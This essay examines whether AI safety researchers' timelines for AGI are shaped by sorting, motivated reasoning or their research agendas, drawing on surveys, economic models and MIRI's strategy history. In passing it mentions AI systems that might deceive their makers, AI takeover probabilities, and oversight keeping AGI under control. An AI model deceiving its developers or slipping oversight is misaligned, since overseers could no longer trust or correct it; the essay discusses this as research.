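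Even a brief look at an unreleased model could justify a large difference in timelines. Suppose that AGI is 5 years away if current methods are enough and 40 years away if they aren't. An outsider who thinks the two equally likely expects to wait 22.5 years on average. An insider who started with the same odds sees the new model do something that is four times as likely if current methods are enough. The insider should now be 80% confident that they are, which cuts the expected wait to 12 years. Their forecasts differ by about a decade, though neither person is biased.

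Once the company releases the model, the outsider can run the same test and should also move to 12 years. If the gap came from a single early look, it should close within months. It could last longer if insiders keep seeing new models first, as they do at AI companies, but outsiders should then keep moving toward the insiders' earlier forecasts.

Something like this may have happened since AI Impacts did its analysis. The AGI researchers' median of 2033 is about the same as the Metaculus median from early 2026. The Metaculus forecasters used a low bar for AGI and may have had quite different reasons, but the early dates still look less like a product of sorting than they did in 2015.

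### How honest colleagues mislead one another

An empirical researcher in the example who asks ten colleagues for their timelines will hear ten medians below 20 years. The answers would be about the same whether AGI were 10 or 40 years away, because anyone with a longer timeline works somewhere else. Agreement among ten people is hard to ignore, but the researcher should learn very little from it.

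*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people allow for this kind of missing evidence. A computer drew six numbers between 50 and 150, and Enke paid participants to estimate their average accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants knew these rules.

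Suppose someone sees 130, guesses high, and is then shown 110, 110 and 150. The four visible numbers average 125, but the two missing numbers must be below 100. Draws below 100 average 70, so the best estimate is about 107. Many participants simply averaged the numbers they could see. A prompt to remember the unseen numbers reduced the error by about half, which suggests that for most of them the difficulty wasn't the arithmetic. An organization could similarly ask who had turned down a job there, or left, before it treats its staff's agreement as evidence.

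Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found the same neglect in an investment game in which players learned from other people's results. The neglect was worse when those other people were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors are pickier about their projects. By analogy, a laboratory whose staff thought hard about timelines before joining would give a more misleading sample of opinion than one whose staff had given them little thought.

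Sorting also affects whom people regard as an expert. In *Mutual Admiration Clubs*, Suen (2008) observed that people use their own beliefs to judge whether others are well informed. Suppose a researcher is 80% sure that AGI will come early, and a stranger is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. If the stranger predicts early AGI, the researcher should think there is about a 60% chance that the stranger is an expert. If the stranger predicts late AGI, the chance should be about 34%. A researcher who is 80% sure of late AGI would draw the opposite conclusions, and both would be reasoning correctly. In Suen's model, like-minded people end up in separate groups, and each group believes it is the better one. This is a problem for the information argument, because an empirical laboratory and a theory group could each sincerely report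 that the people who really understand AI agree with them.

Van den Steen's *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (2005) modeled how hiring gathers like-minded staff around a manager with strong beliefs. His *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (2010) found that shared beliefs are stronger in older, more successful firms. He suggested that success may produce these beliefs rather than result from them. A safety organization that has done well for ten years might therefore be wrong to credit its forecast for that success.

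When dissenters leave, the organization also responds less to new evidence. Suppose that all 1,000 researchers add six years to their medians after a discouraging result. The empirical researchers now range from 11 to 26 years and average 18.5. If everyone now at 20 or above moves to theory, the average among those who stay is 15.5, only three years above the original 12.5. The theory group's average also rises by only three years, because the newcomers have the shortest timelines in it. Both groups look stubborn, and a critic who saw only the averages could easily mistake this for motivated reasoning.

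### Sempere and the missing skeptics

The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, thought that sorting also distorts which arguments get made. He was mainly disputing very high estimates of the risk from AI, but he also doubted that AGI would come soon. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time on convincing arguments about AGI, and that no community had put as much effort into looking for arguments against them. He quoted members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who suggested that this is because someone who finds the case absurd at first sight is unlikely to spend years arguing against it and will probably do something else.

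Suppose 100 equally able people hear the case. Twenty find it convincing and work on it for five years each, while the other 80 each think about it for a week and leave. The 20 believers have put in 100 years of work and the 80 skeptics about 18 months. The skeptics' objections will look weak beside the believers' replies, but might have looked much better after a few years of work. Participants in the discussion compared this to Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics. They also conceded that defenders of evolution had built up a similar stock of arguments against creationists, so the imbalance doesn't show that the better-defended view is wrong.

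Sempere also described believers who say that every newcomer has a different reason for rejecting their view. They can answer each newcomer separately, and nobody ever weighs all the objections together. Tsvi noticed the reverse, that people gave him a wide variety of reasons for expecting AGI soon. His essay suggests that there might be many good reasons, that he might have been talking to "a heavily selected group of people" (he says he was), or that they might have been rationalizing a belief they held for some other reason. A variety of reasons is therefore suspicious but not very informative, whether the reasons are for or against a view.

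Sempere observed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and he suspected social pressure was the cause. Sorting can't explain this if the same people changed their minds after they arrived. But they may have done so because they learned something, rather than because of social pressure, since many of the people building AI live there.

A MIRI employee replied that people had been arguing about AI risk for decades, and that an imbalance of effort matters much less when both sides are looking for their thousandth argument than when they are looking for their tenth. The employee said that readers could find the main arguments and judge them for themselves, and added that machine learning researchers greatly outnumber people who work on AI risk and have financial and social reasons to argue that their field is safe.

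This reply works well when readers can check an argument by thinking it through. It works less well for timelines, which depend more on judgment, and the same employee called reasoning about them "way more uncertain" than the case for high risk. Another reader's reply does apply to timelines. Academics get credit for showing what current AI systems can't do, so a good deal of work that could support longer timelines exists even though no community has organized around it. Much of that work comes from people who never joined the AI safety field, so a safety organization that wants to hear the other side may have to look outside the field. Sempere's own forecast, a 40% chance that advanced power-seeking AI would be feasible by 2070, looks low now.

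## The view that the agenda does not depend on the timeline

Motivated reasoning and sorting can produce a match between forecasts and work only if people think the right work depends on the forecast. Some people in AI safety say it doesn't, at least for their own work. If a project is worth doing whether AGI comes in 3 years or in 30, the people doing it have little reason to favor one forecast over another.

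### Preparing for early AGI without expecting it

The essay *Timelines to what* quantifies the argument for working on scenarios where AGI arrives early because they are neglected, even if one's own median forecast is later. It takes a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, then weights each period by how much one person's work could achieve in it.

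| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Someone who expects only 15% of the important decisions to be made before 2029 should therefore give those years almost half the weight in their plans. The essay applies this to a master's degree that takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes a person 40% more effective in each later year until 2036. The degree is worth taking if the person uses the unweighted shares, but not if they use the weighted ones, because they would miss the years that matter most.

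The weights favor early scenarios partly because few people are preparing for them, so each person's work matters more. Early scenarios are also easier to plan for, since we probably know which companies and countries would be involved and roughly what techniques they would use. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that people can switch from short-timeline to long-timeline work more easily than the reverse.

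In the earlier example, giving triple weight to the early case makes empirical work worth 12*p* + (1 − *p*). Theory is still worth 10(1 − *p*), so the break-even point falls from 0.69 to 9/21, or about 0.43. An empirical laboratory whose forecast fell from 0.8 to 0.5 could honestly report the new number and continue its work. But its agenda would still depend on its timeline, though less than before, because at a forecast of 0.2 it would have to give the early case a weight of nine to justify the same work.

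The weight is also open to bias. *Timelines to what* adapts its weights from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong. Delaney's list of considerations includes reasonable arguments for focusing on either early or late AGI. People who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely can focus on early AGI, because most of the risk they see comes from AGI arriving unusually soon, while people who think catastrophe is very likely can focus on late AGI, because they expect early AGI to end in catastrophe whatever they do. An organization could therefore probably find a defensible weight that suits its work.

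William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, researchers at Forethought, tried to work out the weights more carefully. They estimated that the future is worth 30 to 50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 rather than 2027. They got this figure by multiplying four probabilities, all conditional on AI not taking over.

| Probability | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
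| No tiny group seizes power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They avoid later failures of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

Taylor's estimate for 2027 is almost five times MacAskill's, but the ratios between each person's estimates for the two dates are closer, at 1.29 and 1.54. A researcher who could reduce the risk of takeover three times as much in the early scenario should therefore still work on that scenario. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced people who can start now probably have enough of an advantage there. They doubt that funders do, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For people who want to improve a future in which AI doesn't take over, they tentatively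 recommend planning for AGI around 2045.

They acknowledge that this result is fragile, and that 2027 might have come out as the most valuable date if they had made the estimates on a different day. They had also expected the latest dates to look best, but changed their minds after considering how much more influence China might have by then. It is mildly reassuring that they didn't get the answer they expected, since people reasoning toward a conclusion usually reach it.

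Early scenarios may no longer be neglected within AI safety. Ord thinks the field already hedges strongly against early AGI and may even be betting on it, though he admits he can't see the field's whole portfolio. Delaney suggests measuring how much of the field's effort goes to each timeline. Until someone does, an organization can call the scenario it favors neglected with little risk of being contradicted.

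### Proposals meant to work on any timeline

The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI models, argues that people in AI safety spend far too much time on forecasts. On this view, a plan that has to change with every new forecast was already too fragile, and a pause would help whether AI advances faster or slower than people expect. The leader also describes people who drop a project that might do the most good around 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse. They treat their median forecast for AGI as a deadline, although the project could do some good before that date and AGI may well come after it.

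This is good advice about small changes in a forecast, but it doesn't make the case for a pause independent of timelines. That case starts from the claim that the risk of an AI catastrophe has been "too high and too close" for at least two years, and "too close" is a forecast. Someone who was sure that AGI was 60 years away would have much less reason to stop development now. Another supporter of a pause thought it was the best answer if timelines are short but was less certain if they are longer, because some research might do more good if it had enough time. A group campaigning for a pause therefore has some interest in early dates, though it only needs to believe that AGI might be close.

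A critic replied that forecasts are also useful for persuading people, since most officials don't yet expect very powerful AI within ten years. The leader thought forecasts were a poor way to persuade people, because they cause panic and lead people to quibble over dates.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends planning for the whole range of dates. Kokotajlo's forecast, for example, gives top-expert-level AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. On that forecast, a plan that assumed AI would arrive in the next term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. If AGI comes in 2035, the leading companies may be different and China may make its own advanced chips, so some work should not be tailored to today's world. Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought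 AGI might come too soon for the book to matter. He now considers it one of the best things he has done.

A field that plans this way doesn't have to reverse course whenever its forecast crosses a break-even point. Suppose each doubling of the effort on an agenda adds the same amount of value, scaled by the payoffs in the earlier example. The field should then divide its effort between theory and empirical work in proportion to their expected values. When *p* is 0.8, theory has an expected value of 2.0 and empirical work 3.4, so theory should get 37% of the effort. When *p* is 0.6, the values are 4.0 for theory and 2.8 for empirical work, so theory should get 59%. The same change in the forecast that reversed a single group's choice moves about a fifth of the field's effort.

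That is still a lot of jobs and grants, so people on both sides would have a stake in the number. A broad forecast can also become an excuse, as it did for Ord's mayor beside the volcano, because almost any agenda is right for some date within the forecast's range.

### Leaving unfinished theory to AI researchers

Short timelines threaten theoretical research the most, so theorists would benefit from a defense of it that works even if timelines are short. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that people will be able to direct AIs that do research toward a line of work only if somebody has already developed it far enough to describe. Otherwise, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgment about what to study. Nesov concludes that partial progress in agent foundations is worth making even in the last months before takeoff, and even if humans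 alone would have needed decades to finish the work.

Charbel-Raphaël, another Alignment Forum writer, accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but thought that short timelines made such research about a tenth as useful. It also takes time away from testing current models and working on policy. If the theory is misguided, it might even entrench bad ideas.

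The disagreement comes down to how much theory is worth if AGI comes early. In the example, early AGI cuts theory's value by a factor of ten, to 1 unit, and the two kinds of work break even when the probability of early AGI is 0.75. If theory is worth 2 units, as in the earlier illustration of Nesov's argument, they break even at 0.82. A group that puts the probability at 0.8 should switch to empirical work in the first case and stay with theory in the second. Neither Nesov nor Charbel-Raphaël suggested a way to measure theory's value if AGI comes early.

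Nesov's argument also depends on whether anyone would tell the AI researchers to continue the work. Nikola Jurkovic thought the leaders of AI companies would decide this, so theorists should try to win their respect now. John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, disagreed. He argued that several companies sell access to models close to the best ones, so theorists could direct the AI themselves and should learn to do it well. Other readers doubted that this access would last. Companies might keep their strongest models for their own research, and if progress sped up, a model 90 days behind the best could be far weaker.

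A further objection is that the AI might not be trustworthy. One critic called the argument "cope" that mainly made people feel better about what they were already doing. Another reader thought the same reasoning applied to research on aging, where data that people collect now could help a future AI. This suggests that the argument isn't just special pleading for agent foundations, but it also means the argument supports almost any slow research. Theorists would still have to show that their unfinished work would help an AI more than someone else's.

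David Manheim strongly agreed with Nesov's conclusion. In 2023 he had defended mathematical safety research on other grounds, arguing that much current work on machine learning safety studies problems theorists had identified years earlier. He also distinguished AGI from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In his view, policy and human oversight might keep AGI under control for ten or twenty years but would not be enough for superintelligence. Theorists might therefore have that long to work even if AGI came soon.

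Manheim also answered the objection about opportunity cost. He thought that money was not the main constraint on safety research for language models, and that people who are good at the mathematics are not always as good at machine learning. If a theorist would be half as productive in an empirical laboratory, the break-even point in the original example rises from 0.69 to 0.83. This is a sound reason for existing theorists to stay where they are, but a weaker reason for an organization to train new ones, because new researchers could still learn either skill.

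When a reader asked Manheim whether language models might speed up the theory, he answered that he didn't expect them to help safety mathematics more than they helped AI capabilities. He thought it would be a net loss if they could do this kind of work. He and Nesov both think theory remains valuable on short timelines, but Nesov's reason is that AIs could do the research, which Manheim saw as a danger.

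### When the reasons change and the work does not

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis (2016) imagines Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend says she cares more about human welfare, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is best for that too. Lewis thinks the friend should suspect bias, because the best option by one standard is seldom the best by another, even if the two standards are related. A fast serve helps in tennis, for example, but the fastest servers are not the best players.

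Long and short timelines are also two standards for judging an agenda. If 20 agendas had unrelated rankings on the two standards, the best one on long timelines would have a 1 in 20 chance of also being the best on short ones. The rankings are probably related, which would make the chance higher. Lewis notes that such a coincidence is less surprising when there are few options, when the two standards are closely related, or when people claim only that something is good, rather than best, by both standards. Nesov makes this weaker kind of claim, that it is reasonable to keep prioritizing theory.

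Agent foundations looks at first like a clear case of what Lewis describes, because its supporters have defended it under both long and short timelines. Soares and Fallenstein introduced their research agenda by saying that superhuman AI might be many decades away but it was prudent to start early. Eleven years later, Nesov defended the same kind of research on the grounds that AI might soon be able to take it over.

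The early documents complicate this story. The first version of the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), already said that the research would help whether such systems came in ten years or in a hundred. MIRI (2016) called its general agenda "agnostic about when" AI would reach human level. It also responded to rapid progress in deep learning by assigning half its research team to a new agenda on systems like those that existed then. Nesov wasn't speaking for MIRI, whose leaders had by 2024 lost too much hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The difference between his reasons and MIRI's therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone rationalized.

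One part of the change is harder to explain away. Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because they thought it unsafe to delegate them to machines. They feared that an AI with reasons to deceive its makers could not be trusted to design a system that wouldn't deceive them. They also thought it risky to delegate a task without a solid theory of what the task was. Someone who understands probability theory can ask an AI for better ways to approximate it, but without that theory it would be hard to say what the AI should look for. Nesov thinks even a hopelessly incomplete theory is worth handing over, but if Soares and Fallenstein were right, it would be dangerous to delegate a theory that is still unfinished when AGI arrives.

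People can have good reasons to change their justification for the same work. Aspirin began as a painkiller, and doctors later gave it to heart patients to prevent heart attacks. That change was legitimate because researchers tested the new use separately. The new use also involved different patients and a much smaller dose. If doctors had just announced that the old pills, at the old dose, were also ideal for the heart, patients should have been suspicious.

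When someone gives a new reason for a research agenda, it helps to check whether anyone gave that reason before the agenda was in doubt. Nesov's argument partly passes this test. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that theory would help people ask the right questions when they delegated work to AI, but the full argument came only after short timelines had put the agenda in doubt. That delay is weak evidence of bias, because few people had cause to think about handing research to AI before AI could do much of it.

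People who work on an agenda also get asked to defend it. One of Lewis's readers, who ran a group that encourages giving to charity, said conference organizers had asked her to argue that global poverty was the most important cause, although she was deeply uncertain whether it was. She thought listeners could mistake such a speech for rationalization, and that people who keep defending one view can come to believe it more.

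A stronger test is whether the new reason changes the work. Lewis points out that if animal charities were valuable mainly for their effect on the far future, their supporters should choose the projects with the greatest such effect, but he found that they usually recommended the same projects as before. Jurkovic's reply to Nesov provides a similar test for theorists. If AI agents are going to finish the research, theorists should make their goals convincing to whoever directs those agents, prepare to supervise them, and put off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy. Another reader added that theorists should work out how to check an AI's results. A group that adopts Nesov's argument but keeps proving the same theorems at the same pace has probably not taken it seriously.

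The new reason for the work should also be enough to decide how much of it to do. Nesov's argument shows that theory has some value on short timelines, but not how much. Under the earlier assumption about doubling effort, the share of effort that theory should get depends on both the forecast and how valuable theory would be if AGI came early.

| Probability of AGI within 15 years | Theory worth 0 if AGI is early | Worth 1 | Worth 2 |
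|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| 0.80 | 37% | 45% | 51% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 27% | 38% |

Even if theory is worth 2 units if AGI comes early, its share of funding should fall from 65% to 38% as the probability of early AGI rises from 0.60 to 0.95. Nesov's argument therefore doesn't justify the same theory budget at every probability, and a theorist who accepts it should still expect to lose funding as timelines shorten.

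Empirical laboratories should meet the same standard if AGI takes longer than they expected and they start to justify their work by saying that early scenarios are neglected. *Timelines to what* at least says how much weight the years before 2029 should get. Forethought suggests that detailed plans using existing techniques are most valuable if AGI comes soon, so the work might change if AGI takes longer. The weight given to early scenarios should also fall as more people prepare for them. If a laboratory reaches 2029 without AGI and again gives triple weight to the next two years, it should be able to show that those years are still neglected.

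## Do forecasts differ between groups as their work would predict?

If motivated reasoning or sorting is common among safety researchers, those who run experiments on current models should give earlier dates for AGI than those who do theory. The two groups should give similar dates if most researchers would do the same work on any timeline. Surveys have mostly compared other groups, so much of the evidence is indirect.

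### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). Ninety-one percent of the employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the survey, respondents saw eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They said when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional, whether or not companies would use it. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future.

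The percentages count people, so they can make a moderate difference in forecasts look much larger. If everyone in one group thought a discovery by 2030 was 55% likely and everyone in another thought it was 45% likely, the whole first group might say they expected it and nobody in the second might. Suppose people say yes whenever they think the discovery is more likely than not, and that probabilities within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. The staff's average probability would then be about 70% and the public's about 46%. That 24-point gap is still a real disagreement, but it is less than half the 52-point gap between the percentages of people who said yes.

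The samples also differ. The polling company Morning Consult recruited the adults from people who had signed up for its online panel, and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic polled its own staff in every department and didn't weight the answers. Adults could say they didn't know, and 12 to 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left these adults out of the percentages. Even if 21% had said this about the Nobel question and all of them leaned toward yes, the public's figure would rise only to 52%.

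Employees who are excited about AI may have been more likely to answer. If only a quarter of the staff responded, and 60% of the rest expected the discovery, the figure for the whole company would be about 68%. So the methods could account for part of the gap, but probably not all.

### Three explanations for one gap

Motivated reasoning would produce a gap in this direction. Anthropic sells AI, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a $1 trillion public company. Employees who own shares benefit when investors expect rapid progress. But people who already expected rapid progress are also more likely to apply for a job there, and employees see AI do things that most people haven't seen.

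There is good evidence that Anthropic staff have a different experience with AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the AI agents staff work with interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output also rose when the same employees adopted new AI tools, so the higher output wasn't just due to more productive people choosing to use AI. In the survey, 59% of staff said that AI cut the time for a task it was well suited to by three-quarters or more, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

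The agreement about what AI can already do is harder to interpret. If the staff's only advantage were knowing current models better, we might expect them to rate those models more highly than the public did. Their extra information would have to concern something else, such as how fast the models are improving or what unreleased ones can do. The agreement fits motivated reasoning more easily, because anyone can test a claim about today's AI, while hope can more easily influence a claim about 2030. It fits sorting equally well, if the people who apply to Anthropic are those who agree with the public about the present but expect faster progress.

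Sacher and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in strength. According to Park, they interpret this to mean that staff and the public have much the same theory of the labor market but different experiences of AI. This is mild evidence that staff don't generally believe whatever would be good for the company, since mass unemployment would be bad publicity for it. But people could be biased about how quickly AI will improve and still reason normally about the consequences.

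More than half of the staff also thought that AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with only 5% of US workers. Most people wouldn't want to believe this about their own job, though owning valuable shares might make it easier to accept.

The survey can't settle the matter because the 52-point gap may combine three things: what staff believed before they joined, what they have learned since, and how far their interests have shifted their views. The example below divides the gap among these three, using invented numbers.

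| If the main cause is | Earlier beliefs | Information | Interests | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 40 | 10 | 2 | 52 |
| Information | 10 | 38 | 4 | 52 |
| Motivated reasoning | 10 | 7 | 35 | 52 |

The survey measures only the last column. Polling ten times as many people would measure the 52 more precisely but would not help us divide it.

In a second poll in late September, Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same question, and 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% about a month earlier. If insiders simply see progress first, the public should gradually move toward their view, as it did here. But the poll didn't include staff, whose forecasts may also have moved, so we can't tell whether the gap shrank.

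### Machine learning researchers from 2016 to 2023

Taylor's argument about funding implies that people who make a living from AI should expect AGI early, but for years machine learning researchers as a group did not. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked 352 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of a similar population, using forecasts from 296 people. Grace and colleagues ran further surveys in 2022 and 2023, which Sarma and colleagues summarize.

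| Survey | Median year | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2058 | 42 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The 2019 survey used a less demanding definition than the 2016 survey, since machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents should therefore have given an earlier date than in 2016, but they gave one two years later, which suggests that many people don't pay close attention to the definition.

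Researchers also seem not to have tied their forecasts for machines that could do nearly everything closely to their forecasts for nearer milestones. In 2016, they expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, while in 2019 they expected it by 2034. Their date for machines that could do nearly everything did not visibly change. This may be reasonable, because other tasks could be the bottleneck. But if a forecast barely responds to evidence about progress, other influences could easily affect it.

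In 2023 the median finally moved, by 13 years from the previous year's survey. Researchers' jobs can't have changed much in that time, but ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and everyone could try it. So new evidence that reaches a whole field can apparently move its forecasts by more than a decade. But investment in AI also grew, which increased the rewards for expecting more progress.

The wording of the question has effects just as large. Zhang and colleagues asked some respondents how likely human-level AI was within 10, 20 and 50 years. They asked others how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They then fitted a curve to each person's three answers so that they could get a median from either wording.

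A survey can give people years and ask for the probability by each one, or give them probabilities and ask for the years. The two versions should produce the same forecast. But a researcher might put the chance at 20% within 20 years and 45% within 50, which implies a median more than 50 years away, and still say 30 years when asked when the chance will reach 50%. Zhang and colleagues found that people who were given probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter. At that rate, a 40-year timeline from the first version would be about 17 years in the second.

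That 23-year difference is larger than the 18-year gap AI Impacts found between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. Comparing a theory group's answers to one survey with an empirical laboratory's answers to another could therefore show a large gap, or hide one, purely because the surveys worded their questions differently.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for personal characteristics that predicted forecasts. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with undergraduate degrees from North America, and the 2016 survey had found a similar result. Research agendas seem unlikely to explain this difference. When they added features of the survey itself to the analysis, only question wording remained a statistically significant predictor.

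### The same researchers three years later

Surveying the same people again could be a better test, because it shows whether their forecasts change after their jobs do. Zhang and colleagues tried this, apparently for the first time in AI forecasting. They wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and got 84 replies, of which they could match and use 49. They kept the original definition and wording, so neither could explain a change in the forecasts. The group's median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076.

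The fourteen-year change was not statistically significant, and 49 people are too few to tell us much. If each person were equally likely to move their forecast earlier or later, the number moving later would usually fall between 18 and 31, so even 31 people moving later could easily be due to chance.

The group's median is also weak evidence about individuals. It might have hardly changed even if half the panel had moved their forecasts 20 years earlier and the other half 20 years later. This matters because motivated reasoning would pull people in different directions depending on where they went to work.

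Suppose that ten of the 49 had left universities for AI companies, and that the move shortened their timelines by ten years on average. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 25 years, the difference between the ten who moved and the 39 who stayed would have a standard error of about nine years, so a ten-year effect would be barely distinguishable from noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, Zhang and colleagues would have needed about 300 people, most of the original sample. The panel therefore can't show whether researchers' jobs affect their forecasts.

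### Surveys of safety researchers

The dispute is about safety researchers, but they make up a small part of most surveys. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, including 73 from academics, 18 from people in industry and ten from safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

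| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The safety researchers stand out on both statements. The second is close to the premise of near-term empirical work, that experiments on current models will teach us about AGI. But the safety group's averages on all nine survey statements are multiples of 1/7 (1.86 is 13/7), so only seven people seem to have answered. One person switching from 1 to 5 would have moved an average by 0.57. Most of the safety researchers also came from the same Cambridge fellowship, which may have selected people with similar views.

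The first statement isn't a timeline either. A theorist who expects AGI in 40 years might strongly disagree with it because they think 40 years is barely enough time to prepare. Safety researchers also have a professional reason to disagree, whatever their timelines, because few people would pay for their work if AGI were too far away to worry about.

Field's question about timing was about when we *should* build AGI. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while industry respondents were more divided. If the safety researchers believed what they wanted to be true about AGI, they should have been comfortable with the idea that it was far away, but they rejected that idea more firmly than any other group. This counts a little against simple wishful thinking, though not against a bias that comes from wanting one's work to matter.

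Field put everyone who works on safety into a single category. None of these surveys reports safety researchers' forecasts by research agenda, so none directly tests whether theorists expect AGI later than people who do experiments.

That test could work with 30 people in each group. If the forecasts within each group had a standard deviation of 15 years, the difference between the group averages would have a standard error of about four years, so a ten-year gap would usually be detectable. Everyone would have to answer the same question about the same milestone. They should also say how fast they expect takeoff to be, because a theory group with short timelines can still justify its agenda by expecting a fast takeoff.

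Finding no gap between theorists' and experimenters' forecasts would tell us more than finding one, since a gap would leave the same three explanations as at Anthropic. Sorting and the wish to believe in one's own research should both make theorists' timelines longer than experimenters', so if the two groups gave the same dates and expected similar takeoffs, neither influence could be very strong. The main exception would be if some other pressure, such as the need to raise funds, were pulling theorists back toward early dates.

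## Do organizations change their work when their timelines change?

Surveys mostly compare different people at one moment, while an organization's history shows whether its forecasts or its work changed first. A group that adjusts its forecast to protect its agenda should keep doing the same work even as evidence for a different date accumulates. If the forecast guides the agenda, the forecast should change first and the work should follow. MIRI, the nonprofit that developed agent foundations, is a good case because it has explained its strategy in public for more than a decade and has changed it several times. MIRI may have left out reasons that make it look bad, but it wrote these explanations before it knew how its choices would turn out.

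### The turn to theory in 2013

MIRI used to put much of its effort into public outreach, including an annual conference, but in 2013 it made mathematical research its priority. MIRI (2013) explained that groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun doing outreach with prestige it couldn't match, and that good strategy research was hard to buy. Mathematicians, by contrast, might work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they thought it mattered to society. Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on one draft result within hours. None of these reasons was a forecast. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) kept the same priorities for largely the same reasons.

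Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a transcript of an October 2013 meeting where MIRI's leaders defended the change to three skeptics. Yudkowsky said that nobody else was handling the problem, and that developers would have to design an AI for safety from the start. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, said that technical work attracted abler people and would teach MIRI things about strategy that it couldn't learn by thinking alone.

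The leaders did have timelines, but they disagreed. In online discussions in 2013, Yudkowsky's median for an explosive takeoff was about 2035, while his colleague Carl Shulman's was about 2080. Yudkowsky was the theorist, and Shulman was spending nearly all of that year on strategy research. If theorists pushed AGI into the future to protect their agenda, we would expect Yudkowsky to have the later date. His date was also more than 20 years earlier than the median machine learning researchers gave in the 2016 survey.

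Yudkowsky added that if he expected AGI near the end of the century, he would put almost all his time and funding into launching the Center for Applied Rationality, which trains people to reason better. He might still do some theory because he was good at it, but he would write it mainly for his successors. A later forecast would therefore have moved him away from theory. Long timelines favor theory over experiments on current models, but they may favor training the next generation over both.

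His forecast also left enough time for theory. If AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year until it comes, a median 22 years away implies a 38% chance that it comes within 15 years, far below the earlier example's break-even point of 69%.

### Shorter timelines in 2017

MIRI reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) that its senior staff had come to think short timelines more likely since August 2016. AI was attracting more money and talent, and several leading companies had made AGI their stated goal. DeepMind's AlphaGo had also beaten the best human Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough. On average, MIRI's researchers gave AGI before 2035 a "moderately higher" probability than they had a year or two earlier, but they still thought it could easily take longer.

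MIRI expected shorter timelines to affect its research, because they change which projects can produce results in time and make AGI more likely to resemble existing machine learning systems. But it wrote that it had already been moving in this direction for other reasons and was now moving faster. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) supports this account, reporting that MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein had begun the predecessor of the new research about three years earlier, before the senior staff revised their timelines.

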